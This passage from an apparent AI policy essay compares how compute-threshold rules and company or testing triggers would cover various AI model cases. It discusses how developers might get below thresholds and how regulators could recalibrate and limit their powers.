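| A start-up's weak model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Tested, then released |
| A start-up's model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that matches the leaders when it has tools | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
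| A large laboratory's internal agents, running on a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Covered only if the law requires tests before internal use | Covered | Covered only if the law requires tests before internal use |
| A small company's new scaffold on an old open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Covered only after a retest | Not covered | Covered only after a retest |

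No single column handles all four cases well. Adding the company trigger to the last design would cover the laboratory without requiring a test. The small company's scaffold would still be covered only if the regulator retested old models and found out about new scaffolds.

Developers could also get around the 10^24 threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four methods, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching advanced capabilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using an unusually large amount of inference. A lower threshold leaves less room for each method, but a regulator would still need the power to designate a model below the threshold.

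Regulators could also use test results to adjust the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, describes evaluations as too unreliable to trigger a pause directly but useful for calibration. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was the first to reach some level of hacking ability, and evaluators later found that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP reached it with a public scaffold. The regulator could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^24 for future models. This would account for the scaffold without counting any inference, and developers would know the new threshold before they started training.

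Arnold and Bernardo suggest limits on how regulators use such powers. Reviews would happen on a predictable schedule, and a purpose clause in the law would require updates to target, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field or models that materially increase a named risk. They also suggest exempting a model if months of use showed that it hadn't contributed to that risk. Because a new scaffold can change what an old model does, the exemption should be temporary and end when a retest shows a large gain.
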